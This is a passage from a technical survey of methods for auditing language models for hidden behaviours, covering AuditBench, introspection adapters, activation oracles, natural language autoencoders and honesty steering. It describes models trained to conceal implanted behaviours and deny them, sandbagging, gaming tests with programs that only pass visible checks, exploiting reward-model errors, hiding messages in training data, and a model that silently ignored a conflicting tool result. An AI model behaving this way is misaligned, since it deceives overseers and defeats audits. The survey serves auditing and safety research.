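Skapars and Manino tested four small open-weight models on eight behaviours, with 100 scenarios for each. Their method scored higher than plain Bloom in 30 of the 32 model-behaviour combinations, with about the same computing time. For self-harm encouragement in Qwen3.5-4B, the average score rose from 51% to 100%, and tilting alone reached 99.5%.

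These percentages are the judge's average ratings, not shares of conversations. The 51% counts only the best of several attempts at each scenario, and a single attempt averaged 23.5%. The judge lowers its rating when the user's messages directly ask for the behaviour. The hidden system prompt also asks for it directly, but this doesn't lower the rating because the system prompt isn't a user message.

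The method can change which model looks safer. With plain Bloom, Qwen3.5-4B scored more than 30 points better than Llama-3.2-3B on self-harm encouragement, dangerous medical advice and reinforcing delusions. With tilting, the two models were about equally bad. On self-harm encouragement, no method raised Gemma-4-E4B above 50%, possibly because it sometimes refuses even when instructed to show the behaviour in the hidden system prompt.

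### Would the model have written it anyway?

Skapars and Manino describe their transcripts as examples that are probable under the model. On self-harm encouragement, the tilted responses had a geometric mean token probability of 40%, measured without tilting, compared with 27.5% for plain Bloom, so they were more natural by this measure.

The probability of a whole response is the product of its token probabilities. At a mean of 40% per token, a 100-token response has a probability of 0.4^100, or about 10^−40. Any particular response of that length is extremely improbable, so this alone is no objection. An ordinary response of the same length, with a mean of 27.5%, has a probability of about 10^−56. An auditor needs the combined probability of all the responses that encourage self-harm, which the average token probability doesn't provide.

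A biased coin shows how misleading the average can be. If the coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads. Its average probability per toss is 60%, compared with about 51% for a typical sequence. But 100 heads would come up only about once in 10^22 attempts, because there is only one such sequence and an enormous number of mixed ones. Similarly, tilting could select responses made of individually likely words that the model would almost never combine.

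The floor doesn't prevent this, because it applies to one token at a time. Three tokens that each have a probability of 1 in 1,000 would all pass, although the chance of choosing all three is 1 in a billion. In practice, removing the floor hardly changed the behaviour scores or the average probabilities.

A better test is to sample the model without tilting and count how many replies it takes to get one that is equally bad. Skapars and Manino did this for six combinations of model and behaviour, using single replies to the same messages. They needed between 11 and 898 ordinary replies, with a median of about 49, for the best one to match the average score of a tilted reply. Self-harm encouragement in Qwen3.5-4B needed the most. A widely used model could easily produce that many replies to similar messages, so this is good evidence that at least some of the behaviour occurs without tilting.

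The counts are still not rates, because they match an average over 100 scenarios, and taking the highest of 898 scores also selects for the judge's mistakes. The ordinary replies differed from the ones tilting produced. In the main experiments, tilting affected three replies in a row, so a whole conversation could be much rarer than a single reply.

An auditor who finds a worrying transcript this way should repeat the baseline test with the same user messages and no tilting. If the behaviour never appears, the tilted transcript shows only that the model can write such a response when a hidden instruction encourages it to.

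### Why amplified behaviours don't fit the three classes

Zeng and colleagues classify a trait by how its score responds to a steering vector. The methods here amplify behaviours without a trait vector, so an auditor can't use the results to assign a class. The auditor could report that a behaviour was "rare at baseline and amplified by logit differences", but would need to test it with a steering vector before calling it "steerable".

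The rule would also misclassify many rare behaviours even if it allowed other kinds of amplification. Goodfire made "I HATE YOU" 100 times more common, but it still appeared in only one response in 50. If those responses scored 100 and all others 0, the average score would rise from 0.02 to 2. This gain is far below the cutoff of 10, so the rule would classify the behaviour as intractable.

When a trait is intractable because the model refuses to write examples of it, tilting may fail for the same reason, as it may have with Gemma. Comparing two versions of the model doesn't require it to follow an instruction to misbehave, so comparison is the better option if the auditor has an earlier version and suspects the trait arose after it.

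## Asking the model and reading its activations

Prompting, steering and fine-tuning aim to produce a response that shows the behaviour. An auditor can instead ask the model about itself, or translate its activations into words, and look for a description of the behaviour, such as "I give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic".

A description of a hidden behaviour is most useful when nobody has identified the behaviour or knows its trigger, since prompting and steering are then likely to miss it. The model's weights must still encode the behaviour, so a method that reads this information might describe it without the trigger. The auditor would then know what to test for. The main difficulty is that these methods also produce convincing descriptions of behaviours the model doesn't have.

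### Models that keep a secret

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained three kinds of model that use a piece of knowledge but deny having it:

- The Taboo model gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", but never says it.
- The Secret Side Constraint model receives a plain instruction and a second one in Base64, a code that turns text into a string of letters and digits. It follows both but never reveals the coded one.
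- The User Gender model gives answers that suit a woman (or, in another version, a man) but denies knowing the user's gender.

A small language model acted as the auditor. It was told what kind of secret to look for and guessed the secret from one exchange and the output of one method.

The best black-box methods had the model continue text that was about to reveal the secret. One prefilled the response with "My secret is:". In the other, the researchers wrote a conversation in which the assistant refuses to tell the secret but invites a guess, then had the model complete the user's next message, which starts by confirming the answer. This may work because the model learned to keep the secret only when writing as the assistant. The three white-box methods were the logit lens, a search for the words whose vectors best match the activations, and sparse autoencoders.

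The table gives the results when the prompt directly demanded the secret. For Taboo and User Gender, the figures are percentages of correct guesses, and chance is 50 for User Gender. For Side Constraint, they are a judge's similarity scores for the best of five guesses.

| Information given to the auditor | Taboo | Side Constraint | User Gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exchange only | 1 | 13 | 50 |
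| Logit lens | 4 | 21 | 66 |
| Words matched to activations | 3 | 52 | 58 |
| Sparse autoencoder descriptions | 1 | 26 | 87 |
| Prefilled response | 4 | 96 | 95 |
| Completed user message | 7 | 97 | 98 |

Completing the user's message was the most effective method on all three models, although it rarely worked on Taboo. Cywiński and colleagues found that training had strongly suppressed the secret English word, and that asking for it in another language helped.

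White-box methods can fail when a model refuses to reveal a secret, because it can refuse without using the secret, and its activations may then not contain it. The Taboo model did need its secret word to answer an ordinary request for a hint. When the auditor saw such an answer, matching words to the model's activations raised the auditor's success from 42% to 85%. On ordinary questions to the User Gender model, sparse autoencoder descriptions raised it from 52% to 85%. The same tools didn't help in this way when applied to the original model, so they were probably detecting the secret. An auditor should therefore read a model's activations while the model does something that the suspected behaviour would affect, rather than while it answers questions about the behaviour.

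These results probably overstate how well the methods would work in a real audit, where nobody tells the auditor what kind of secret to look for. Cywiński and colleagues also acknowledge that a longer conversation might have uncovered the secrets without any special technique.

### Training models to describe themselves

Another approach is to train an adapter that makes a model report its own behaviour. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, call their version diff interpretation tuning. They fine-tuned 4,660 copies of a model, each to bring up a particular topic, such as basketball, when the user's message starts with a specific three-digit code. They then trained one LoRA adapter that makes any of these copies name its topic when asked.

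The test used 100 copies that the adapter had not been trained on. For Qwen3-4B, the answers given with the adapter scored 4.76 out of 5 for closeness to the true topic. The same copies' answers scored 1.21 without the adapter, and guesses based on their answers to 20 ordinary questions scored 1.38. The adapter therefore revealed, without the trigger, behaviours that ordinary questions did not.

However, an adapter trained on hidden topics scored only 1.25 on models fine-tuned on news stories. Goel and colleagues also trained adapters to name the trigger code instead of the topic, but these failed on all 100 test copies of each of five models. The researchers suggest that recovering a trigger may be inherently harder than identifying a topic. For example, a program can check a password against a scrambled copy, so someone who reads the program will learn what the password unlocks but not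 the password itself.

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, extended the approach to many kinds of behaviour. Their method has four steps:

1. Fine-tune several hundred copies of one model, each with a known behaviour. These range from mentioning tidal pools in any context to playing down fire risks.
2. Write a first-person description of each behaviour.
3. Add one shared adapter to each copy in turn, ask general questions about the copy's behaviour, and train only the adapter to produce the correct description.
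4. Collect the adapter's descriptions of copies held back from step 3, have a judge score them, and train the adapter to prefer accurate descriptions to inaccurate ones.

The same adapter has to answer the same questions differently for different copies, so it can succeed only by using information in each copy's weights. Much of this information seems easy to elicit. In Qwen3-14B, adding one fixed vector at a single layer made correct descriptions 2.4 times as common as with no adapter. A single vector can't store hundreds of descriptions, so most of the information must already have been in the model.

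Shenoy and colleagues tested an adapter for Llama 3.3 70B on the 56 AuditBench models, which had learned not to confess. An investigating agent found the hidden behaviour in 59% of runs with the adapter, compared with 53% for the next-best method and 44% for the best white-box method. With the adapter, 50 of the 56 models described their behaviour correctly at least once. This is a big improvement on diff interpretation tuning, which transferred poorly. They credit larger models, more varied training and the added fourth step, and consider model size the most important.

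The descriptions can still leave out what an auditor most needs to know. The researchers made nine models that comply with harmful requests written in a cipher. With the adapter, the descriptions revealed the willingness to comply in seven of them, but never mentioned the cipher. The researchers also tested a copy of the model with 52 hidden biases, all of which serve to exploit errors in the reward model. With the adapter, its descriptions revealed 16 of the biases, compared with two without it, but never stated their purpose.

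### How often the reports are false

Shenoy and colleagues describe the rate of false reports as high. When they applied the adapter to the original model, many of the reports described behaviours from the adapter's training set that the model didn't have. They don't give a rate for this, and AuditBench scores don't reflect false reports, because the agent makes ten guesses about each model and needs only one to be right.

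They do give a rate for sandbagging. With an adapter trained partly on sandbagging models, Cedar and Oak, the two sandbaggers from the UK AISI game, claimed some form of sandbagging in 33.0% of responses. AuditBench models, which don't sandbag, did so in 15.8%. Suppose one model in ten sandbags, and an auditor sees one such claim from a model picked at random. The probability that the model is sandbagging is

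(0.1 × 0.330) / (0.1 × 0.330 + 0.9 × 0.158) ≈ 19%

One claim therefore roughly doubles the probability but leaves it low. Many responses from the same model give a better estimate of how often it makes the claim, but a model that isn't sandbagging could have an unusually high rate for some other reason. Two sandbaggers are too few to set a threshold, and Shenoy and colleagues had no benign models of this size to use as controls. The details of the claims were also usually wrong, because they repeated subjects and passwords from the adapter's training data.

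The adapter works better on behaviours that a model acquired after the adapter was trained. In a test of two AuditBench behaviours, 22% and 26% of responses described the behaviour when it was new, but only 8% and 10% did when the model used to train the adapter already had it. The method is therefore better suited to auditing fine-tuned versions of a known model than to auditing a completely new one.

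### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) insert the activations into the oracle's input alongside a question, such as what secret word the activations represent. The training tasks include answering questions with known answers, classification, and predicting the text around an activation.

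In one example, an oracle revealed a Taboo model's secret word. According to the abstract published by MATS, a programme for AI safety researchers, the best oracles matched or beat earlier white-box methods on all four test tasks and beat every other method on three.

The oracles have done worse in other people's tests. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, presented at ICML 2026, found that the public oracles for Qwen3 often gave answers too vague to prove wrong, and made up details when asked for specifics. Many apparent successes could be explained more simply by the oracle reconstructing the nearby text from the activation and answering from that, which doesn't help an auditor who already has the transcript.

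*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) proposes partial remedies, such as better training conversations and using activations from several layers. An auditor can also check for this problem by giving the same question and transcript to an ordinary language model. If that model gives the same answer as the oracle, the oracle's answer adds no evidence about the audited model's internals.

### Natural language autoencoders

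A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation without being asked a question. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) build one from two copies of the audited model. The verbaliser turns an activation into a short text, and the reconstructor estimates the activation from that text alone. Training rewards the verbaliser for texts that lead to accurate reconstructions.

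If h is an activation, r its reconstruction and m the average activation, the fraction of variance explained is

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − r‖²) / (average of ‖h − m‖²)

where ‖ ‖² is the squared distance. If the activations have an average squared distance of 0.5 from m, and the reconstructions miss by 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. The NLAs in the paper reached 0.6 to 0.8.

A good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that the text is true, or even that it means what it appears to mean. The two models could, for example, develop a private code. Paraphrasing the texts, reordering their points and translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the texts' ordinary meaning.

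The texts still contain many false details. For a passage about Korean history, an NLA named a chronicle the passage didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about general themes were true more often than claims about specific details, and that claims were more reliable if they recurred at several nearby words. They could check only claims about the text the model was reading, and claims about the model's reasoning may be less accurate.

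In their NLAs for Claude models, the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Chen (2026) found that the rate grew in NLAs for open models, and proposed a different training method that limits this growth. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) improved accuracy by having a judge reward true claims during a short final phase of training. When they did this throughout training, the texts became vague.

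### Reading Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used NLAs in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release. An early version sometimes replied in Russian or another language to prompts written entirely in English. In one case, the prompt mentioned vodka, but the word did not seem to cause the Russian reply. The NLA texts referred to Russian before "vodka" appeared, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed the drink to champagne. The texts suggested that the model represented the user as a native speaker of another language. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training data, and they found examples with prompts translated into English but responses left in the original language.

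In another case, the model called a calculation tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA texts suggested that it had worked out the answer beforehand and relied on its own result. The researchers confirmed this with attribution graphs, which estimate how much each internal feature contributes to an output.

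Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) also used NLAs to look for evaluation awareness that the model had not put into words. It generated NLA texts at 50 random points in the model's responses in each transcript, and counted the transcript as showing awareness if a grader flagged any of them. This happened in 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive actions while coding, although the model never mentioned being tested. The rate was 26% on problems from SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and less than 1% in real conversations.

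A single flag is enough to count a transcript as aware, which makes false alarms more likely. If the grader wrongly flagged one text in 1,000, about 5% of transcripts would count as aware by mistake. Few real conversations count as aware, so false alarms must be rarer than this in them, but they may be more common when a task merely looks like a test.

Nobody can observe directly whether the model suspects a test, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the measure responded to changes that should raise or lower suspicion. Steering the model towards evaluation awareness raised the measure on all six evaluations they tried, and steering away lowered it. Making prompts more realistic lowered it or left it unchanged on all 11 evaluations, although some differences were small enough to be due to chance. This is good evidence that the measure tracks awareness, but the percentages aren't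 reliable estimates of how often the model suspects a test. On a blackmail test, the model stated its suspicion more often than the NLA detected it.

NLAs also helped in a more difficult audit, of a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with the 52 biases. An auditing agent had to discover that the model knew it was exploiting errors in the reward model. Agents without access to the training data succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time with other tools. The NLA didn't significantly increase the number of individual biases they found. The introspection adapter revealed individual biases but not their purpose, so an auditor could reasonably use both tools. The two tests used different underlying models, so this comparison is only suggestive.

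NLAs seem less useful for explaining why a model gave a particular answer. Bazzani and Mossing tested whether NLAs could show that a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. Neither longer training nor any of their improvements to the method raised the score after the first 100 training steps. Bazzani and Mossing also cite a 2026 experiment by Karvonen and colleagues on predicting whether a change to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. Predictions made with NLAs and other activation readers were no better than those made from the transcript alone. To check whether a hint caused an answer, an auditor can remove the hint and ask again.

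### When self-report and behaviour come apart

*The Personality Illusion* compared 18 models' answers to personality questionnaires with their behaviour in realistic tasks, and found a gap between the two.

Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, looked for the cause inside four open-weight models. They applied the same steering vectors both when the models answered two questionnaires and when they played two games in which a player collects rewards at a growing risk of losing them. They counted an effect only if it was more than 3.5 standard deviations above the average effect of random vectors.

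Vectors made from descriptions of risk-taking people or broad personality profiles changed self-reports in 31 of 40 combinations of method, model and questionnaire, but changed behaviour in none of the 40 combinations with games. Vectors made from the model's own choices in a game changed behaviour in all 16 combinations, but usually affected self-reports no more than random vectors did.

Vectors made from instructions for a particular game seemed to change both how the models behaved and what they said about risk. But after the researchers removed superficial cues, such as a preference for larger quantities, only 32% of the effect on behaviour remained. By combining a vector for behaviour with an opposing one for self-report, they made the models' statements about risk contradict their behaviour in 69% to 89% of cases, depending on the model.

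This also matters for the steerable class, because one of the description-based methods follows the recipe for persona vectors. Such a vector can therefore change how a model describes itself without changing its choices. An auditor who finds that steering raises a trait's score in chat should also test whether it changes the model's decisions.

The study covers only one trait, in models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. It shows that steering can make self-report and behaviour diverge, but not how often they diverge in an unsteered model. The vectors made from choices kept only 7% of their effect when the researchers moved them from one game to the other, so these models may have no general risk-taking tendency for a self-report to describe. An auditor should prefer self-reports about behaviour in specific situations, which are also easier to test.

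### From a description to a behavioural test

An auditor should treat a description as a hypothesis. Before testing behaviour, it helps to apply the same reading method to a comparison model, such as the original model. If an introspection adapter makes that model report the same behaviour just as often, the report probably comes from the adapter's training.

The auditor then turns the description into a prediction about the model's ordinary responses, without the adapter. Suppose a fine-tuned model reports that it gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. The auditor could write 50 research proposals with obvious flaws and submit each one twice, once from a user who claims to work at Anthropic and once from a user who names no employer. A judge that doesn't know which version it is reading counts the responses without any criticism. With invented numbers, the results might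 be:

| | User claims to work at Anthropic | User names no employer |
|---|---|---|
| Audited model | 46 of 50 | 5 of 50 |
| Original model | 6 of 50 | 5 of 50 |

This result would confirm the description, and the comparison with the original model suggests that fine-tuning caused the behaviour. If the audited model had instead praised 46 proposals in both columns, it would flatter in general, and the description would be wrong about the trigger.

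An auditor who tests many descriptions may confirm a false one by chance. If each of ten false descriptions independently has a 5% chance of passing its test, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%. The auditor can require stronger evidence for each description or repeat any successful test with new prompts.

A failed test doesn't always refute the description. The model may need a trigger that it leaves out, as the adapter's description left out the cipher. The auditor can still use the description to search for prompts, make a steering vector or run the fine-tuning test.

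Descriptions of a model's internal state need a different kind of check. The auditor can look for a cause in the training data, or change something that should affect that state, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did by making prompts more realistic.

### What a description alone allows an audit report to say

Without a behavioural test, auditors can report only what the method produced. For example, they could write, "With an introspection adapter, the model described giving uncritical feedback to Anthropic researchers in 30 of 100 responses, compared with two of 100 for the original model. We have not yet observed the behaviour." Readers need the comparison to judge the 30 responses because it indicates how often the adapter invents this behaviour.

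The 30% measures only how often the model described the behaviour, so the report should not use it to estimate how often the behaviour occurs. A description also doesn't establish which of the three classes a trait belongs to.

When an auditor uses an NLA, the report should quote the relevant texts and state how many activations the auditor read and how they chose them. A theme that recurs across many texts is a better reason for further work than one striking sentence.

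An auditor can't conclude that a model lacks a behaviour just because no description mentions it. Six of the 56 AuditBench models never described their hidden behaviours correctly, even with the adapter.

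## Which methods find which hidden behaviours: results on AuditBench

Researchers usually test an audit method on models they chose themselves, so success rates from different papers are hard to compare. Sheshadri and colleagues released AuditBench in February 2026 to provide a common test. It consists of an automated investigator and 56 models with known hidden behaviours, which the investigator tries to identify using different tools.

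### How the models learned to hide their behaviours

Each main AuditBench model is a version of Llama 3.3 70B that plays a fictional assistant called PRISM-4 and has one of 14 behaviours. The researchers implanted each behaviour in two separate sets of models. For the first set, they fine-tuned each model on 3,000 conversations in which an assistant shows the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary conversations. For the second, they trained each model on 40,000 invented documents about evaluations in which PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour.

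Many of these models described their behaviour when asked. Sheshadri and colleagues report in a post about the benchmark that models trained on conversations confessed in about 9% of responses to test prompts, and those trained on documents in about 51%. Training a model on documents that describe a behaviour evidently makes it easier for the model to describe that behaviour.

The researchers then trained the models not to confess. They used automated attacks to extract confessions and had a language model rewrite the responses to remove the confessions. They trained some models only to imitate the rewritten responses and others with a method called KTO, which also uses the original confessions as examples of what to avoid. After KTO, confession rates fell to about 1% for models trained on conversations and 2% for those trained on documents.

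The 56 models include four versions of each of 14 behaviours, combining two ways of implanting the behaviour with two ways of training against confession. After this training, all 56 models still showed their implanted behaviour more often than the original Llama model did in 50 scenarios designed to bring it out.

### What the investigator found

The investigator is an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. It can write system prompts, send messages and continue conversations, and in 12 of the 13 set-ups it also has an extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it makes ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run succeeds if a judge model marks at least one guess as correct. Sheshadri and colleagues ran each set-up 16 times on every model, for a total of 896 runs per set-up.

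| Tools available to the investigator | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Chat alone | 35.5% |
| Chat and scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Chat and scaffolded user messages | 53.2% |
| Chat and scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Chat and one of these three tools without scaffolding | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Chat and transcripts from Petri | 30.9% |
| Chat and honesty steering | 22.3% |

The three best tools are black-box. Text completion has the model continue plain text, without the formatting that marks a conversation. With user messages, the model writes what the user would say. With scaffolding, a second language model writes 20 or 100 varied inputs for the tool, runs them all and returns the results. Without it, the investigator has to think of the inputs itself, and the same three tools did no better than chat alone.

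The order of the three best tools is uncertain. They differ by only a few percentage points, and the 896 runs cover just 14 behaviours, so a different selection of behaviours could easily change the order.

Shenoy and colleagues reported 59% for a newer method, the introspection adapter, which was ahead of every other tool at the time. Scaffolded text completion reaches 58.0% in the revised version of AuditBench, so the adapter may no longer have a meaningful lead.

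Tools with similar averages can find different behaviours. Giving the investigator Petri's transcripts lowered its overall success rate, but it identified the habit of agreeing with users' mistakes in 41 of 64 runs with them, compared with 17 for chat alone. It identified a behaviour that protects animals in 37 runs with Petri and 60 without. Petri used its default scenarios, which mostly give the model an opportunity for serious sabotage and have little to do with most of the 14 behaviours. An auditor who can run two investigations should probably run one with Petri and one without, instead of using only the method with the higher average.

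### How much depends on the training

Averaged over the tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models, which had learned their behaviour from documents and had learned by imitation not to confess it. It succeeded in 22.2% of runs on the hardest group, which had learned their behaviour from conversations and been trained with KTO.

| How the model learned its behaviour | Training against confession | Average change from adding a white-box tool to chat |
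|---|---|---|
| Documents | Imitation | +6.7 points |
| Conversations | Imitation | Less than 1 point |
| Documents | KTO | −3.5 points |
| Conversations | KTO | −3.8 points |

The white-box tools were the logit lens, sparse autoencoders, activation oracles and two kinds of steering. On average, they improved results on one group, barely changed them on another and worsened them on the other two. On the hardest group, nine of the 12 extra tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points.

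The high average for scaffolded text completion comes mainly from models trained on documents. It reached 86.6% on those trained not to confess by imitation and 82.6% on those trained with KTO. Its overall average was 58.0% across four groups of equal size, so it averaged only about 31% on the models trained on conversations. On a benchmark with three times as many conversation models as document models, it would average about 45%.

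This makes sense because a model trained on documents about PRISM-4 is likely to write a similar document when it continues plain text. Rank truncation, the weight-comparison method from *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, shows the same split. Auditors who don't know how a model acquired its behaviour shouldn't expect any of these tools to perform at its average rate.

One reader who commented on the post by Sheshadri and colleagues had expected white-box tools to suffer less, because the training had targeted only black-box attacks. The reader saw the white-box tools' weak results as a significant setback for using them in auditing. Another reader agreed that current white-box methods hardly beat black-box ones, but argued that much better white-box methods may exist, because researchers have explored only a small part of what is possible.

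Two features of the experiment support the more cautious reading. First, Sheshadri and colleagues chose the settings for their tools using 12 of the 56 models, and all 12 had learned by imitation not to confess, so the settings may suit the KTO models less well. Second, the sparse autoencoders, logit lens and activation oracles read activations from 50 general prompts meant to investigate the model. A model may not use its hidden behaviour when it answers such prompts, which was also a problem with the secret-keeping models of Cywiński and colleagues.

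### Evidence that the investigator did not use

A tool can provide useful evidence without helping the investigator reach the right answer. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. They measured the quality of the evidence separately, for example by having a judge who knew the true behaviour decide whether a tool's output pointed to it. The judge's task is much easier than the investigator's, because the investigator has to work out what the behaviour is.

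One of the models expresses scepticism about AI regulation, but only when a conversation turns to specific laws. In the version trained on documents and by imitation, the investigator identified this behaviour in one of 16 runs with chat alone and in eight of 16 with sparse autoencoders. The autoencoders returned features related to AI governance and criticism of government, which prompted the investigator to ask about AI policy.

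The sparse autoencoder tool gives the same list of features every time, so all 16 runs had access to the same evidence, but only half succeeded. On this model, activation oracles led to 14 successes, and scaffolded prefilling and scaffolded text completion led to 15 each. The case shows that white-box evidence can make a large difference, but not that it was necessary.

The investigator also underused some tools. In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion without scaffolding, it never used that tool. When it could prefill a response, it often supplied words the model would probably have written anyway, which defeats the purpose.

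Other evidence was misleading. After reading Petri's summaries, the investigator questioned the model only about a third as often as it did with chat alone. In half of these runs, its questions were about ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation, that were unrelated to the hidden behaviour.

The investigator also sometimes had the right evidence but misinterpreted it. One model becomes more enthusiastic as a conversation continues. Petri's summaries described this directly, but the investigator took it for sycophancy. Another model writes programs that pass the visible tests without solving the problem. Sparse autoencoders identified features related to the input and output formats of programming competitions, but the investigator asked only general questions about puzzles and code.

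The investigator's limited ability may explain much of this. Claude Haiku 4.5 is far behind the best models at the end of 2026, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect the gap to narrow as agents improve. A stronger agent might try more inputs without scaffolding. It could still follow false leads, because an honest-sounding confession to a fault the model doesn't have would mislead many people too.

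Scaffolded user messages are a better example of a tool that the investigator could use. With them, it found Contextual Optimism, the behaviour of giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, in 15 of 16 runs on the model trained on documents and 14 of 16 on the one trained on conversations. The investigator rarely found it with chat alone, and none of the white-box tools helped. Both models had learned by imitation not to confess.

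When these models wrote messages as the user, the messages often described the user as an Anthropic employee. The investigator then compared how the models treated users from different AI companies and noticed the favouritism. The method is particularly useful here because it revealed the trigger, which steering and introspection adapters often fail to do. It worked even though training on conversations had adjusted only the models' predictions of the assistant's messages, not the user's. An auditor could try this method early, since it needs no access to activations. It does need control over the conversation's formatting, which many commercial services don't offer.

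### Two opposite results for honesty steering

Honesty steering did worst of all the tools, at 22.3%. Sheshadri and colleagues made the steering vector by taking the difference between the layer 40 activations, at the last token, of one honest and one deceptive response to the same conversation. The tool adds 0.75 times this vector at every token and shows the investigator the normal and steered responses side by side.

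Honesty steering often produced false confessions, and the investigator wasted time on them. A different steering vector, made from the difference between opening words that invite a confession and ordinary opening words, did better in the same benchmark. On the easiest group of models, it beat chat alone for eight of the 14 behaviours, so the poor result for honesty steering doesn't apply to steering in general.

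In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (April 2026), Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues gave the AuditBench investigator a new honesty-steering tool. With this tool, the investigator discovered the hidden behaviour in about 83% to 91% of runs. They report 35% to 39% with the original honesty tool and 42% to 44% without steering on the same kinds of model.

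They made their vector from 50 scenarios in which an assistant has made a specific mistake, such as missing a security flaw in a code review, and the affected user asks about it. The model answered each user both honestly and dishonestly. They averaged the activations over each response and trained a simple classifier to separate the honest responses from the dishonest ones, which gave a direction for honesty and a boundary between the two kinds.

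The tool steers only tokens on the dishonest side of the boundary. Suppose p is a token's position along the honesty direction, m is the boundary and s is a target on the honest side. The two versions of the rule are:

- Target: if p is below m, move the token to s.
- Mirror: if p is below m, move the token by 2α(m − p), where α is the strength. With α = 1, this reflects the token across the boundary.

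Tokens at or above m stay where they are. For example, with m = 2, s = 5 and α = 1, the rules change three invented positions as follows:

| Position before steering | Ordinary steering, adding 3 | Target | Mirror |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| 4 | 7 | 4 | 4 |

The real settings were much stronger. The best target was 36 standard deviations beyond the average honest response. That number exaggerates how extreme the target is, because averages over whole responses vary less than single tokens, but the target is probably still far outside the natural range. The mirror rule used α = 4, so it moved tokens four times as far as a reflection would.

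Herbster and colleagues credit both the new rule and the new examples for the improvement. They didn't test the new vector with ordinary steering on AuditBench, so they can't say how much each contributed. Their results on MASK, a test of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure, suggest that the rule mattered less. The model's honesty score was 53.6% without steering, 77.1% with ordinary steering using the new vector, 81.2% with the target rule, and 75.5% with the mirror rule.

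The examples, the layer and the steering strength are therefore more likely explanations. The new vector was applied at layer 26 instead of layer 40. A related post, *Restoring model alignment via honesty activation steering*, also reports that the direction from a set of contrasting examples is often not the best one, and describes trying sets that show different kinds of dishonesty.

Herbster and colleagues tested the new tool only on models trained on documents, the easier half of AuditBench, so its performance on models trained on conversations is unknown. Scaffolded text completion, the best black-box tool on the document-trained models, reached 82.6% to 86.6% without access to activations. The new tool therefore seems to be about as good on those models.

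Steering also lowered the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 82.2 to 65.8 with the target rule and to 78.9 with the mirror rule. This loss matters less for an audit than for a product, if the auditor checks every lead on the unsteered model. But the study doesn't report how often steered models confess to behaviours they don't have, and false confessions were the main problem with the original tool.

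### When a behaviour seems beyond the reach of steering

The two results came from similar models with the same hidden behaviours, yet the first result alone might have led auditors to conclude that steering could not expose these behaviours and even hindered the audit. When a steering vector fails, an auditor should therefore report only that this vector did not reveal the behaviour at the layers and strengths tested. Before claiming that steering cannot reveal the behaviour, the auditor should at least try several layers, a vector made from different examples, and a positive control.

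Neither honesty result can establish that a behaviour is steerable or intractable, because honesty steering aims to make the model describe the behaviour rather than exhibit it. AuditBench then measures whether the investigator guesses the behaviour. A model could describe its flattery under honesty steering without flattering the user more.

Sheshadri and colleagues tried persona vectors for characters such as a pirate and a paranoid person, but left these vectors out of the benchmark because they did worse than the other steering vectors on the 12 models used for tuning. The characters were unrelated to most of the hidden behaviours, so this isn't a test of the three-class procedure either.

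### Where the 14 behaviours might fit

The grouping below into natural, steerable and intractable behaviours is an interpretation based on the descriptions and results of Sheshadri and colleagues, who did not sort the behaviours this way. Only a steering test of each behaviour could confirm the classes.

| When the behaviour appears | Behaviours | Likely result at baseline |
|---|---|---|
| In ordinary replies | Flattery, self-promotion, seeking an emotional bond | Visible, and possibly strong enough to be natural |
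| With a particular user, topic or task | Contextual Optimism, opposing AI regulation, favouring Russia's interests, protecting animals, agreeing with users' mistakes, inventing citations, faking solutions to programming problems, leaving loopholes in reward functions, hiding messages in training data | Weak, unless the test questions happen to include the trigger |
| More strongly as a conversation continues | Growing enthusiasm, defending the dignity of objects | Weak in single answers |

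Flattery is the most plausible candidate for the natural class, because chat alone reliably identified it. This may not hold for other models. Kane and colleagues dropped six models from their fine-tuning test, including the flattering version of the smaller Qwen3-14B. They kept a model only if it showed its behaviour in more than half of its responses to suitable prompts, and clearly more often than the original Qwen3-14B. The flattering version may still flatter often, because it would also fail if the original flattered nearly as much.

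How Contextual Optimism is classified depends on the test questions. Suppose the model scores 95 for uncritical praise when the user works at Anthropic and 20 otherwise. If four of the 40 questions mention Anthropic, the baseline score is (4 × 95 + 36 × 20)/40 = 27.5, so the trait can't be natural. If all 40 mention it, the baseline is 95, and the trait is natural because steering can raise the score by only 5 points.

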